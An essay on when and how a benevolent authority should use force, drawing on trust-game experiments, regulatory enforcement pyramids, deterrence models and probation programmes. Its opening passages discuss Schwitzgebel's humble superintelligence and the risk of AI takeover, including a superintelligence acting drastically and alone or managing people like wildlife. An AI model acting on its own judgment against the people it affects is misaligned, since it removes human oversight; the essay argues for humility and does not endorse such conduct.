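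In *Humble Superintelligence*, a January 2026 blog post about how a superintelligent AI should behave, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a kind of ignorance that intelligence alone does not remove. He suggests that a superintelligent AI might have to carry out all of another such AI's reasoning itself to predict what the other will do. Neither can do this in time if each is using its full capacity to respond to the other. So even an authority that knew far more than its human subjects could be unable to foresee the results of intervening in a world that contained its equals. If it had no equals, most of Hayek's argument would fail.

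### Fallibility

An authority that is probably right will sometimes be wrong, and it can correct only some of its mistakes. So it should prefer steps it can reverse, even if that means giving up some benefit.

Suppose that an authority is 90% sure that a compulsory change would do people 10 units of good, and that if it is wrong the change will do 50 units of harm. Imposing the change at once is worth

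0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

on average, which is better than doing nothing. But suppose the authority could first try the change in one town. The delay would reduce the benefit to 9, and if the change turned out to be a mistake, the trial would reveal this after only 5 units of harm. The trial is worth

0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 5 = 7.6.

With these numbers, the authority should run the trial unless it is about 98% sure that it is right.

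When the effects of force can't be reversed, compensation can partly make up for them. Locke said that if his prince ordered him to become a merchant, he would obey, because the prince could make good his losses if the business failed. He would not let the prince choose his religion, since no prince could compensate him for the loss of his soul.

Schwitzgebel applies this kind of caution to an agent far more capable than anyone around it. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Schwitzgebel thinks the danger is real, but he also thinks people might be able to design such an AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Even when a humble AI believed it was right, it would allow a significant chance that those who disagreed were right instead. His example is a professor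 who knows far more about Kant than her undergraduates and could out-argue any of them, but accepts that a student may be right on some point of interpretation. It may help her to imagine an expert who disagrees with her, and an AI could imagine another superintelligence with the opposite view.

A cautious AI would take a small step, see how people reacted, and reassess. A multilateral AI would seek the support of others before acting, including other AIs with different goals, and would not manipulate them to get it. Schwitzgebel's reason is that the world is riskier when every agent does whatever it calculates to be best. If any one agent can bring something about alone, it may happen even though 99% of them think it a mistake. If 100 well-meaning agents each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that some drastic act is for the best, the chance that at least one of them does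 it is about 63%. This danger disappears if only one authority has the power to act, but then nobody can stop it when it makes a mistake.

Schwitzgebel's models for this caution include Edmund Burke, who thought that sudden change to long-tested institutions was likely to make things worse, and Daoism. He imagines a Daoist superintelligence that looks on human beings as a nature lover looks on wild animals, and lets nature take its course even when that is painful. A commenter on the post found this dangerous because it could give such an AI almost unlimited licence to experiment on people or manage them. The objection seems right, since park rangers who love deer still decide how many there should be without consulting them. Humility in Schwitzgebel's sense includes taking seriously the views of the people affected, and an authority can leave people alone without doing that.

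The main difficulty for the argument from fallibility is that waiting may be the irreversible mistake. If an authority consults widely while one man murders another, nobody can reverse the result, so an authority cannot assume that the gentlest course is the easiest to undo. Schwitzgebel limits his principle to disruptive interventions, and stopping a murder disrupts very little that anyone would want to keep.

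The argument also weakens as the authority becomes more reliable. In the example, an authority that was right 99% of the time should go straight ahead. But an authority can be 99% sure without being right 99% of the time, and its subjects may find it hard to check whether its confidence matches its accuracy if it understands the matter much better than they do.

### A person's own good and harm to others

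If a man is about to stab his neighbour, Mill and Kant would both let the police stop him, because the life at stake is not his own. The police can stop him by holding his arm, without changing his beliefs. They don't need to know his tastes or plans, as long as they can see that he is about to stab someone. So the arguments from autonomy, futility and knowledge, which count against forcing people for their own good, hardly count against stopping them from harming others.

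But the police may have misunderstood what they saw. The knife may be a stage prop, or the man holding it may be defending himself. Because they can be wrong, they have a reason to be reluctant to use force, whether they are protecting a man from himself or protecting his neighbour from him. When a life is at risk, the chance of a mistake is a reason to shout a warning if there is time and to use no more force than they need, but it is not a reason to walk away.

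The threshold in step 5 should therefore be higher when an authority wants to use force on someone for her own good than when it wants to protect others from her. A supreme ruler, who directs how people live, has to answer all four arguments, whereas a guardian mostly has to worry about being wrong.

Forced quarantine is a harder case, because the person may be no danger to anyone and has usually done nothing wrong. Suppose a traveller sat next to a passenger with a serious infection, and officials want to confine the traveller for ten days. There is a 10% chance that she is infected. If she is infected and goes free, she will infect two other people on average, and each of them will lose 100 days of healthy life. In the terms used earlier, p is 0.1 and H is 200, so letting her go does 20 days of harm on average. Confining her takes ten days from her. Quarantine therefore does less harm on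 average, but nine out of ten travellers in her position will lose ten days without protecting anyone.

It isn't obvious that the harm principle covers those nine, because they would not have harmed anybody. But officials cannot tell which traveller is infected, and each of them imposes a risk on others. Mill also held, in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, that each person must bear a fair share of the sacrifices needed to defend society from injury. Kant's test for a just law was whether a whole people could possibly agree to it. They could agree to confine everyone who had been exposed, but not to let the rich go home, just as Kant thought they could never agree to a war levy that fell on some estate owners and spared others of the same class. So the argument from autonomy does not forbid quarantine, but it affects the terms. If the traveller is making a sacrifice for everyone else, a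 fair share probably means that everyone else should pay her lost wages.

The objections that force is futile and that officials know less than the people they coerce matter less for quarantine. A locked door contains an infection whatever the traveller thinks, but if quarantine is harsh enough, people will hide that they were exposed, much as Proast warned that cruelty would defeat its own purpose. Although the traveller knows her own plans better than the officials do, she doesn't know whether she is infected.

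Fallibility matters most, since the officials will be wrong about nine travellers in ten. That is a reason to find out sooner who is infected, but not a reason to let the traveller go, because her confinement will end and they can compensate her for it, whereas they cannot undo a fatal infection. If a reliable test is available on the third day, nine of the ten travellers can leave then, and the total time in confinement falls from 100 days to 37. Even if the test missed one infected traveller in five, it would save about 64 days of confinement for every ten travellers, with an average loss of at most 40 days of healthy life. If each infection took away 1,000 days of healthy life instead of 100, that loss would be up to 400 days, and the officials should keep all ten travellers for the full ten days.

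Now suppose the infection is already spreading in the town, and the officials want to lock an uninfected woman of eighty in her house for ten days to keep her from catching it. The argument that force is futile doesn't apply here, because locking her in might well save her life. But she may prefer to spend those days with her grandchildren, and she knows better than the officials what that is worth to her. If she would put nobody else at risk by going out, Mill would let the officials warn her and argue with her, but not lock her in.

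## What experiments show about unused sanctions

The arguments for step 3 mostly concern what force does to the person who suffers it. A threat can also affect people who would have behaved well anyway and never suffer the penalty. An employee who often stays late may stop once her manager starts docking pay for arriving late. If people react like this, an authority that has the power to punish but doesn't use it might get more cooperation than a harsher one, and perhaps more than an authority with no power to punish.

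Public-goods games are poorly suited to testing this because a low rate of punishment in them is hard to interpret. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, used a game in which one player had to decide in advance whether to threaten punishment. They could then compare people who had no sanction available, people who threatened one, and people who could have threatened one but declined.

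### The game

Two strangers, an investor and a trustee, start with 10 units of money each. The investor sends the trustee any part of his 10, and the experimenters triple it. He also names the sum he would like back. The trustee sees both amounts, returns whatever part of the tripled sum she likes, and the game ends. If he sends all 10, she has 40, and if she returns 20, they both finish with 20. A selfish trustee would keep all 40. An investor who expected that would send nothing, and both would stay at 10.

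In a second version, the investor could also attach a fine of 4, which the trustee would pay if she returned less than he had asked for, but which he would not receive. He decided whether to attach the fine when he sent his transfer, and the trustee knew his decision before she made hers. If everyone cared only about money, every investor would attach the fine, since a selfish trustee returns nothing without it and up to 4 with it.

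Fehr and Rockenbach recruited students at the University of Bonn, had them make their decisions in a polling booth, and let nobody play twice. In the first experiment, 24 pairs played with no fine available, and in another 45 the investor could threaten one. Of those 45 investors, 30 threatened a fine and 15 chose not to.

| | Pairs | Investor sent | Trustee returned, as a share of the tripled sum | Investor finished with |
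|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 24 | 6.5 | 40.6% | 11.3 |
| Fine threatened | 30 | 6.8 | 30.3% | 9.2 |
| Fine available but declined | 15 | 8.7 | 47.6% | 13.8 |

An investor needs a third of the tripled sum back to break even. Investors who threatened the fine got back less than that on average and finished with less than the 10 units they started with. A third of the trustees they threatened returned nothing. Every trustee whose investor chose not to threaten the fine returned something, and 7 of the 15 returned 15 units or more.

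Many trustees also paid the threatened fine. Those who paid had returned 2.94 units on average, and those who met the investor's demand had returned 9.5. Since the average for the whole group was 6.0, about 16 of the 30 must have paid.

### Whether it paid to have the option

The 45 investors who had the option finished with an average of

(30 × 9.2 + 15 × 13.8) / 45 ≈ 10.7,

which is less than the 11.3 that investors earned when there was no fine. The power paid only for the investors who held back, and two-thirds of them did not. If each group's average had stayed the same, about 46% of investors would have had to decline the fine for the option to pay for investors as a whole.

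A benevolent authority would also consider how the trustees fared. They finished with about 22.8 on average when investors had the option and 21.8 when investors did not, so investor and trustee together were about equally well off in both versions.

Fehr and Rockenbach ran a second experiment with 50 new pairs to test whether investors had threatened fines because they misjudged how trustees would react. They showed the investors diagrams of what earlier trustees had returned with and without the threat of a fine. The diagrams made no difference, and 34 of the 50 investors still threatened the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that people want to punish cheats even when they lose money by doing so.

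That isn't the only possible explanation. An investor looking at 15 dots on a diagram might reasonably doubt that they would predict his own partner's behaviour. People also tend to think that others care more about money than they do themselves, and Fehr and List (2004) suggest in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* that this bias is a reason for choosing the fine. Whatever the reason, step 5 requires restraint that most of these investors lacked even after seeing that it had been profitable, so an authority may still punish when it has good evidence for holding back.

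### How much the comparison can bear

The investors chose for themselves whether to threaten a fine, so the generous ones may have ended up in one group and the greedy ones in the other. This matters less than it might seem, because the experimenters matched the players at random and each trustee knew only how much her investor had sent, how much he wanted back and whether he had attached the fine. His character could therefore influence her only through those choices.

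The size of the transfer is a more serious problem, because investors who declined the fine also sent more, and trustees who received more tended to return more. Measuring returns as a share of the tripled sum corrects for part of this. Fehr and Rockenbach also used a regression to adjust for how much each investor had sent and asked for, and estimated that the threat reduced the return by 4.56 units (p = 0.020, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the threat had no effect). The evidence for the unadjusted gap between 30.3% and 47.6% is weaker (p = 0.054). Houser, Xiao and colleagues pointed out in *When Punishment Fails* (2005) that some of that gap might have nothing to do with the threat, because investors who threatened had sent a smaller part of their money. The regression answers much of their objection, though no adjustment can be precise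 with only 15 investors in one group.

The gap between 40.6% and 47.6% matters more for the restraint argument, because it compares having no power to fine with having that power and not using it. Fehr and Rockenbach report no test of this difference. If returns varied as much among their trustees as among the students in Fehr and List's later experiment, the standard error of the gap would be about 8 points, so chance would often produce a gap of 7. The first Bonn experiment is therefore decent evidence that choosing not to threaten a fine worked better than threatening one, but very weak evidence that it worked better than having no power to fine.

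Fehr and List did test that difference. They ran the game in Costa Rica with 126 students and with 76 chief executives from the coffee-milling industry. The executives played for ten times as much money as the students, so the fine would cost an executive $8. Everyone played both versions, with a new partner each time.

| | Returned, no fine available | Returned, fine threatened | Returned, fine declined | Investor's average without the option | Investor's average with the option |
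|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn students | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Costa Rican students | 31.6% | 34.9% | 52.9% | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Costa Rican executives | 44.1% | 32.7% | 61.4% | 11.8 | 12.6 |

In both Costa Rican samples, trustees returned more when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to than when no fine was available. The difference was significant at the 5% level for the executives but only at the 10% level for the students. After adjusting for the size of the transfer, it was significant at the 5% level for both. Fehr and List call this a hidden return of incentives. They think trustees see a declined threat as an act of trust and repay it.

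Investors in Costa Rica also earned slightly more on average when they had the option to threaten a fine than when they didn't, the opposite of what happened at Bonn. Neither paper reports a test of this difference, and all three gaps are small, so it remains unclear whether the option benefits investors who are free to misuse it. Investors usually misuse it, if misuse means making a threat that leaves them poorer. The executives threatened the fine less often than the students, but across these three samples and the second Bonn experiment, only 59 of 196 investors chose not to threaten it.

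Threatening a fine is also less consistently harmful than the Bonn figures suggest. Among the Costa Rican students, trustees who faced a fine returned about as much as trustees in the version without one. Fehr and List found that the threat significantly reduced returns, compared with that version, only among the executives.

### Greed and distrust

Fehr and Rockenbach thought that trustees were reacting mainly to unfairness. If the trustee returns two-thirds of the tripled sum, both players finish with the same amount, so an investor who asks for more wants to end up with more than the trustee. When investors asked for two-thirds or less, trustees returned 43% without the threat and 35.2% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.603). When investors asked for more than two-thirds, trustees returned 60.1% without the threat and 22% with it (p = 0.024). Nearly half of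 the trustees who faced both a greedy demand and the threat of a fine returned nothing.

Fehr and Rockenbach use this to explain why punishment raises contributions in public-goods games but backfires here. Someone who punishes a free rider does so for the group, and the other members see the punishment as legitimate, whereas an investor who backs a greedy demand with a fine punishes for his own profit.

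This is encouraging for a benevolent authority, at least if its subjects can tell that it wants nothing for itself. But the evidence is thin. The published averages imply that only about four of the 15 investors who declined the fine had made a greedy demand, so the 60.1% figure comes from about four trustees.

Fehr and List conclude instead that people find a threat hostile in itself, or see it as a sign of distrust, even when the demand behind it is fair. Their executives asked for almost exactly an equal split on average, whether or not they threatened the fine, yet trustees returned only about half as large a share under the threat. But among the executives who threatened, the standard deviation of the demand was 26 percentage points, so many of them probably asked for much more than an equal split, and greed could still explain part of the result.

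The same incentive can also seem more or less hostile depending on how it is described. Fehr and List cite an experiment in which Fehr and Simon Gächter described the same deal to workers in two ways. People worked much less when the deal was described as a pay cut for shirking than when it was described as a bonus on top of a lower basic wage.

Houser and colleagues tested whether the investor's intentions mattered. They gave each player $10 and used nearly the same game, but in some pairs chance decided whether the trustee would face a fine, and the trustee knew this. They focused on demands for no more than an equal split. Trustees who faced no threat typically returned something, but less than the investor had asked for. Those who faced a fine that was small compared with the demand most often returned nothing. It made no difference whether the investor had chosen the fine or chance had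 imposed it, a finding the researchers kept in the version they published in 2008. They suggest that a threat shifts people's attention from what would be decent to what would be profitable.

If they are right, a small penalty would change how people think whether the authority imposing it is kind or selfish. They found that trustees reacted differently to unfair demands, so fairness still matters, but a fair demand does not make a weak threat safe. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Fehr and List's hidden return. A trustee who escapes the fine by luck has no one to thank, so she should return less than one whose investor deliberately spared her. Until someone explains the conflict, the argument for restraint should not rely on people being grateful for it.

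### Weak penalties and strong ones

Most of the investors at Bonn who threatened a fine asked for much more than it could enforce. On average they wanted about 14 units back. A trustee who cared only about money would rather pay the 4-unit fine than return 14, so the fine was much too small to deter her even though it was certain.

The fine could have enforced a modest demand. In an example from Fehr and List, the investor sends 1 unit, asks for all 3 that the trustee receives, and threatens the fine. Even a selfish trustee would return the 3 units rather than lose 4, so the investor finishes with 12. That is more than investors at Bonn averaged when they threatened the fine, and slightly more than they averaged when no fine was available. But the two players together end with only 22 units, compared with about 33 in the version without a fine, because the investor sent so little.

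Houser and colleagues found the same dependence on strength. When the fine was large compared with the demand, most trustees returned everything the investor had asked for. *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?* (Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson, 2015) also found that punishment could reduce cooperation in a game where one player's generosity invites another's, but not when the punishment was stronger. Together with Gächter's results for stronger sanctions in public-goods games, this suggests that strength matters at least as much as good intentions.

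In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar with payments. As Houser and colleagues describe their experiment, people who received a little money for a task did it worse than those who received nothing and those who received more. In "A Fine is a Price", published the same year, Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy. Lateness did not return to its old level when the centres dropped the fine.

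These findings complicate step 5, which recommends milder means before force. A small fine is milder than a large one, but an authority that imposes a small fine may lose people's goodwill without getting them to obey, and the day-care centres did not regain that goodwill when they abolished the fine. An authority that follows step 5 should probably start by explaining what it wants and asking for it, and be wary of penalties too small to deter anyone.

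### What an authority could lose by threatening

People also resent forms of control other than penalties. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied an employer who could require a minimum effort from a worker. The requirement prevents the worst shirking, but people who would have done more than the minimum can respond by doing less. Falk and Kosfeld found that the second effect could outweigh the first, so that participants did less for an employer who controlled them.

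Suppose seven out of ten workers would freely do 30 units of work each, and the other three would do nothing. The employer gets 210 units. If she imposes a minimum of 10 and the willing workers cut back to 20 in annoyance, she gets only 170. If she imposes a minimum of 20 and they cut back to 25, she gets 235. Control is therefore most likely to backfire when most people are willing, the minimum is low, and the willing do much more than they could be forced to do.

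Many things authorities want are like this. A tax office wants people to volunteer information it could never find itself, and a school wants parents to do more than the law requires. Laws against violence are different because they require only that people not attack one another, and someone who would never attack anyone has no extra restraint to withdraw. If the police treated her as a suspect, she might become less willing to help with an inquiry, but she wouldn't start attacking people. So the experiments give a guardian much less reason than a supreme ruler to withhold threats.

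Experienced managers seem to make a similar distinction. The economist Truman Bewley, whom Fehr and List quote, reported that good managers seldom punish people to make them cooperate. They use punishment and dismissal mainly "to deter and weed out bad characters and incompetents" and to protect the company.

The investor who declines the fine also differs from the authority in the restraint argument. Once he has declined it, he cannot punish the trustee whatever she does, so he has renounced the power in the sense used earlier, though only for one occasion. A reluctant police officer can still draw her gun, and the people around her know that. The hidden return that Fehr and List found is therefore a response to someone visibly giving up a power, and it may not extend to an authority that keeps a threat in the background.

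A standing threat may give less offence than a personal one. Fehr and List suggest that few couples sign prenuptial agreements because bargaining over the terms of a divorce seems distrustful, and that marriage law helps by setting those terms for them. A law against theft applies to everyone, so no shopper needs to feel accused by it. This is plausible, but a fine imposed by chance also gives nobody reason to feel accused, and Houser and colleagues found that it still reduced returns when it was small. An impersonal law probably needs an adequate penalty as well.

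The stakes were modest in all these games. At Bonn, investors earned about €4 and trustees about €7 for half an hour, and the fine was worth about €1. Small stakes alone can't explain the results, because the executives in Fehr and List's experiment earned about $65 each and reacted to the threat at least as strongly as the students. But the players were strangers who would never knowingly meet again, so a trustee could not learn over several years whether an authority was fair, or test how much it would tolerate.

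The worst thing a trustee could do in these games was keep money that an investor had chosen to send her. An investor who feared this could send nothing and keep his 10 units, but people who live near a violent man have no such option. As far as anyone could tell from the returns, no trustee set out to hurt her partner. Threats backfired because they reduced people's willingness to do more than they had to, and a man who is planning to stab his neighbour has no such willingness.

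## Escalating slowly while staying credible

Step 5 is to try milder means before force, but the experiments with fines suggest that mild penalties can backfire. The authority also has to seem willing to go further, even though its reluctance is obvious. People who regulate mines, banks and food factories face both problems all the time, and criminologists who studied them have developed a procedure for using force reluctantly.

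### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known version of slow escalation is the enforcement pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had already used the idea in work on coal-mine safety. His paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, delivered in 1989, gives an example with six levels. A regulator who finds a fault starts at the bottom and moves up only if the firm still doesn't comply.

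1. Persuasion: an inspector explains what is wrong and asks the firm to put it right.
2. A warning letter.
3. A civil penalty, which is a fine that needs no criminal conviction.
4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Closing the plant or suspending the firm's licence.
6. Revoking the licence, which puts the firm out of business.

The rungs can differ between industries, but the shape matters to the theory. It is widest at the bottom because most enforcement should happen there.

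The regulator also eases off once a firm complies again. John Scholz, a political scientist, had modelled regulation as a repeated game in which a firm can comply or cheat and a regulator can be lenient or strict. A good strategy in many such games is tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, then retaliating, then forgiving once it cooperates again. Scholz assumed that firms want only to keep their costs down. Braithwaite gives similar advice but assumes that firms have mixed motives. He thinks that most companies obey most laws because they are laws, that some obey only when it pays, and that the same executive can be law-abiding in one situation and calculating in another. If inspectors rely on persuasion alone, calculating firms will exploit them. If they rely mostly on punishment, they offend people who meant to comply, teach the industry to look for loopholes,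 and spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

The middle rungs make the regulator's threats credible. Braithwaite observes that many agencies have only one effective power, suspending or withdrawing a licence, which is too drastic to use except in extraordinary cases. If losing its licence would cost a television station 1,000, but the station sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being taken off the air for a minor breach, the expected penalty is 1. If the regulator could also impose a fine of 20, and the station thought this 50% likely, the expected fine would be 10.

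Braithwaite hypothesizes that the further an agency can escalate, the more of its work it can do by persuasion, because a firm that resists mild measures knows that severe ones can follow. He calls agencies that work like this "Benign Big Guns". The idea came from a study that statistically grouped 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. It included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks and seize gold, and the Broadcasting Tribunal, which could close a station. A lawyer for a consumers' association described the tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

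Braithwaite offers his theory tentatively because the study did not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency might leave its powers unused because firms obey it or because it has grown too friendly with them. He also wonders how far a regulator could get by bluffing. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), who applies the pyramid to tax in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds a condition to the claim. She expects most taxpayers to comply without coercion if the tax authority is legitimate and takes seriously what people democratically want, though they also know that it has coercive powers and can use them.

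### The pyramid in the field

In a study published in 1994, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai compared how well Australian nursing homes met legal standards at two inspections. Homes improved if their inspectors made disapproval plain but treated the staff with respect. They got worse if the inspectors stigmatised them or were so understanding that they expressed no disapproval. Inspectors were not assigned to homes at random, so other differences between the homes may explain part of this. But the study is some evidence that the mildest step of enforcement works only if the inspector says clearly that something is wrong.

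Nielsen and Parker (2009) point out in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers have rarely tested the theory as a whole. One difficulty is that the theory can mean either tit for tat or something closer to restorative justice, in which the regulator tries to build a firm's commitment to the law through discussion. In a companion study of Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses managed compliance better, and had better attitudes to it, when they saw the regulator as both strong and fair. Seeing the regulator as a threat had some effect on how they managed compliance. However, only a minority of businesses thought the regulator behaved responsively at all. The study relies on businesses' perceptions, and a business that already took the law seriously may have had more pleasant dealings with the regulator.

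The inspectors may also find the procedure hard to carry out. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed inspectors, interviewed them and carried out a survey. Inspectors responded differently to comparable cases, and various obstacles kept them from using the approach they thought best. Businesses also tended to find the inspectors more coercive than the inspectors meant to be. A restaurant owner may therefore see a threat in advice that an inspector considers friendly, and the experiments with fines suggest that she may resent it.

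Critics also complain that regulators seldom have the whole pyramid. Braithwaite concedes much of this in his remark about licences, since an agency with only the top rung can't escalate gradually. An agency that can only write letters has the opposite problem, because firms will learn that nothing follows. Some writers would give up the fixed order. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, mention two alternatives, choosing a response by why the firm broke the rule or by how much risk it creates. Explaining the rule is the obvious remedy for a bakery that has misunderstood how to store eggs, but it only gives more time to an owner who understands the rule and has worked out that breaking it is cheaper. The pyramid would treat both alike at first, which makes sense only if the inspector can't tell them apart.

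The most direct challenge to the big-gun idea comes from research on political resistance. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites work by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent campaigns against regimes were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones. Peaceful campaigns with a violent fringe also did worse than disciplined nonviolent ones. The article concludes that the big-gun idea fails as a general theory, since it predicts that movements able to escalate to armed struggle would do better. Unlike a regulator, a protest movement depends on winning over soldiers and bystanders, whom violence frightens away. But a regulator also needs people's cooperation, so a maximum penalty that horrifies them could do more harm than good even if the regulator never uses it.

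### Why a known reluctance invites challenge

Suppose a challenger gains 1 if the authority yields and loses 3 if it enforces, and let q be the chance that it enforces. Challenging pays on average if

(1 − q) × 1 > q × 3,

which means whenever q is below 25%. An authority with a reputation for patience could easily fall below that. The pyramid even guarantees it for a first offence, since a regulator who always begins with persuasion gives every firm one free breach. It can make the free breach worth less by requiring the firm to undo the gain, for example by handing back what it saved on safety equipment.

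Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, found a deeper difficulty. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each knows what happened in earlier towns. A competitor who stays out earns 1, and the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which earns each of them 2, or start a price war, which earns them both nothing.

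If everyone reasons backwards from the last town, the chain never fights. In the twentieth town it has no later entrants to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor there will enter whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't protect the twentieth, so the chain will share in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning works back to the first town, so every competitor enters and the chain earns 40 when it could have earned 100. Yet it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few entrants to deter the rest. Selten thought sensible people clearly would not follow the backward reasoning, and that explaining why would need a theory of limited rationality.

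A benevolent authority is in the chain store's position whenever it punishes an act that is already over. The punishment does harm and can't undo the act, so its only benefit is to deter other people, and after the last offender there is no one left to deter. The more the authority dislikes doing harm, the more it will want to let that offender off. But its position is better than the chain store's in two ways. A state doesn't know which offender will be the last, so the argument against punishing, which works backward from the last offender, can't begin. And force that stops a harm in progress is worth using even if it deters no one, so a threat to pull an attacker off his victim is believable even from someone who hates violence.

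In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson resolved the paradox by adding a small amount of uncertainty about what the players want. Suppose the competitors think there is some chance that the chain likes price wars and would fight every entrant. If the chain shares the market even once, they learn that it doesn't like price wars. A chain that hates price wars therefore has a reason to fight early on, because fighting keeps the competitors unsure.

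With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if he thinks a price war is more than 50% likely. In the last town, he has to be more than 50% sure that the chain likes fighting. In the second-last town 25% is enough, because a chain that dislikes fighting may still fight to protect its reputation. The figure halves with each earlier town. If the competitors initially think there is only a 10% chance that the chain likes fighting, the first 17 stay out. At 1%, the first 14 still do. The chain may in fact dislike fighting, but it never has to fight while they stay out.

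The chain-store model shows how an authority that almost never uses force can still deter people. Slow escalation can be consistent with the model, even though yielding once destroys the chain's reputation, because a warning counts as yielding only if people expected something worse. If a regulator has announced that it will warn first and fine second, sending the warning shows that it is following its procedure. It loses its reputation if it then sends a second warning instead of the fine. A gentle authority can build a reputation for keeping its word more honestly than a reputation for ferocity, and it doesn't need to keep people uncertain about what it will do.

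*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes an evolutionary model in which keeping people well informed can undermine deterrence. Some challengers give up some of their payoff to learn a defender's reputation before deciding whether to attack. If they learn only what the defender did last time, deterrence can survive. If they learn exactly how often each defender fights, defenders come to fight just often enough to deter the challengers who check. Defenders then hardly differ, so checking is no longer useful and fewer challengers do it. Eventually all challengers attack and all defenders yield. An authority that enforces only as often as it must to deter challenges may therefore be less safe than it looks.

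People also estimate the risk of punishment partly from their own experience. Tyler (2024) explains in *Perceptual Deterrence* that being punished matters because it changes how likely people think punishment is next time.

### Punishing one person first

The criminologist Mark Kleiman thought an authority could be credible without being able to punish many people. His report *When Brute Force Fails* (2005) starts from the fact that a police force or a court can deal with only so many cases. When offences increase, each offender's risk of punishment falls, so more people offend, and the reverse happens when offences decrease. The same town with the same police can therefore settle at either a high or a low crime rate. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) compares this to a classroom. A teacher whose pupils are otherwise well behaved can give her full attention to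 one who throws a spitball, but if two others are already fighting, she has no time for him, and the class learns that it can get away with almost anything.

His remedy is easiest to see with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15. The authority can punish only one person in each round. Al chooses first, and Bob sees his choice. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment, which costs him $7.50 on average, so breaking it is cheaper than obeying. If only one of them breaks it, he pays $15 for certain. Al knows that Bob will break the rule if he does, so in each round both break it and one is punished.

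Now the authority announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al obeys, because he would certainly pay $15 otherwise. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he obeys as well. Neither is punished, although the authority has no more power than before. Kleiman extends this to any number of people. The authority publishes the order in which it will punish offenders, and since nobody wants to be the highest offender on the list, nobody offends.

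The longer list works only if each person is confident enough that everyone above him will obey. Bob obeys only if he is at least two-thirds sure that Al will, because if Al offends, the authority uses its one punishment on Al and Bob goes free. Suppose that each person has a 5% chance of offending recklessly, whatever the penalty. The eighth person can be 70% sure that none of the seven above him will offend, so he obeys. The ninth can be only 66% sure, just under the two-thirds he needs, so he offends. One punishment per round still controls eight people, when previously it could not control two, but an authority that faces many reckless people needs more capacity to punish as well as a better order.

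Outside the classroom, Kleiman recommends concentrating on one group of offenders or one neighbourhood until it is under control, then using the freed resources on the next. The authority has to tell people it is doing this. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of policing programmes that warn particular offenders directly, quotes an older description of the deterrent threat as "a form of advertising". In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, Braithwaite (2018) adopts Kleiman's concentration, combines it with the pyramid and with social support for offenders, and warns of the dangers of too little deterrence as well as too much.

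Kleiman also warns against judging success by the number of offences. If a city closes its parks at midnight because of muggers, there will be few muggings in the parks after midnight, but only because the public has lost the use of them at that hour. He would rather measure the danger to someone who did walk through the park.

### HOPE in Hawaii and elsewhere

Probation lets an offender live at home if he keeps to conditions such as meeting a probation officer and not taking drugs. American probation officers often tolerated a string of violations until one more led a judge to revoke probation and send the offender to prison, often for a long time. The officers had few options between persuasion, at the bottom of the pyramid, and prison, at the top.

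In 2004, a judge in Hawaii named Steven Alm began to do the reverse. His programme, Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), starts with a warning in open court that every violation will have consequences. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, explain how the programme carried out that warning. New probationers took about six drug tests a month at random times, while ordinary probationers took one a month on a date they knew in advance. Anyone who failed or missed a test had a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically went to jail for a few days, or longer for repeated violations. Officers reported each violation on a two-page form, because they could not have written a long report every time, and the average hearing took less than seven minutes. The programme began with 35 people and grew to 1,500 over four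 years. If it had started with 1,500, violations in the first weeks would have overwhelmed the courts, and they could not have carried out the threat.

In a pilot study of frequent violators, about half never missed or failed a test in their first year, and 22% missed or failed three or more. Participants spent about as many days in jail for violations as similar offenders on ordinary probation, but only a third as many days in prison. Judges at first gave sentences of different lengths for violations and found that longer ones worked no better.

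Hawken and Kleiman also ran a randomised trial. After a year, the share of people arrested was 26 percentage points lower under HOPE than under ordinary probation, and the share of positive drug tests was 33 points lower. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, reported that courts sentenced HOPE probationers to an average of 138 days behind bars, compared with 267 for those on ordinary probation. By 2015, 28 states had similar programmes. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that other places might not get the same results, partly because Hawaii's probation officers were unusually well trained.

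Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation across counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. They report the experiment in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), and the main results also appear in the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018).

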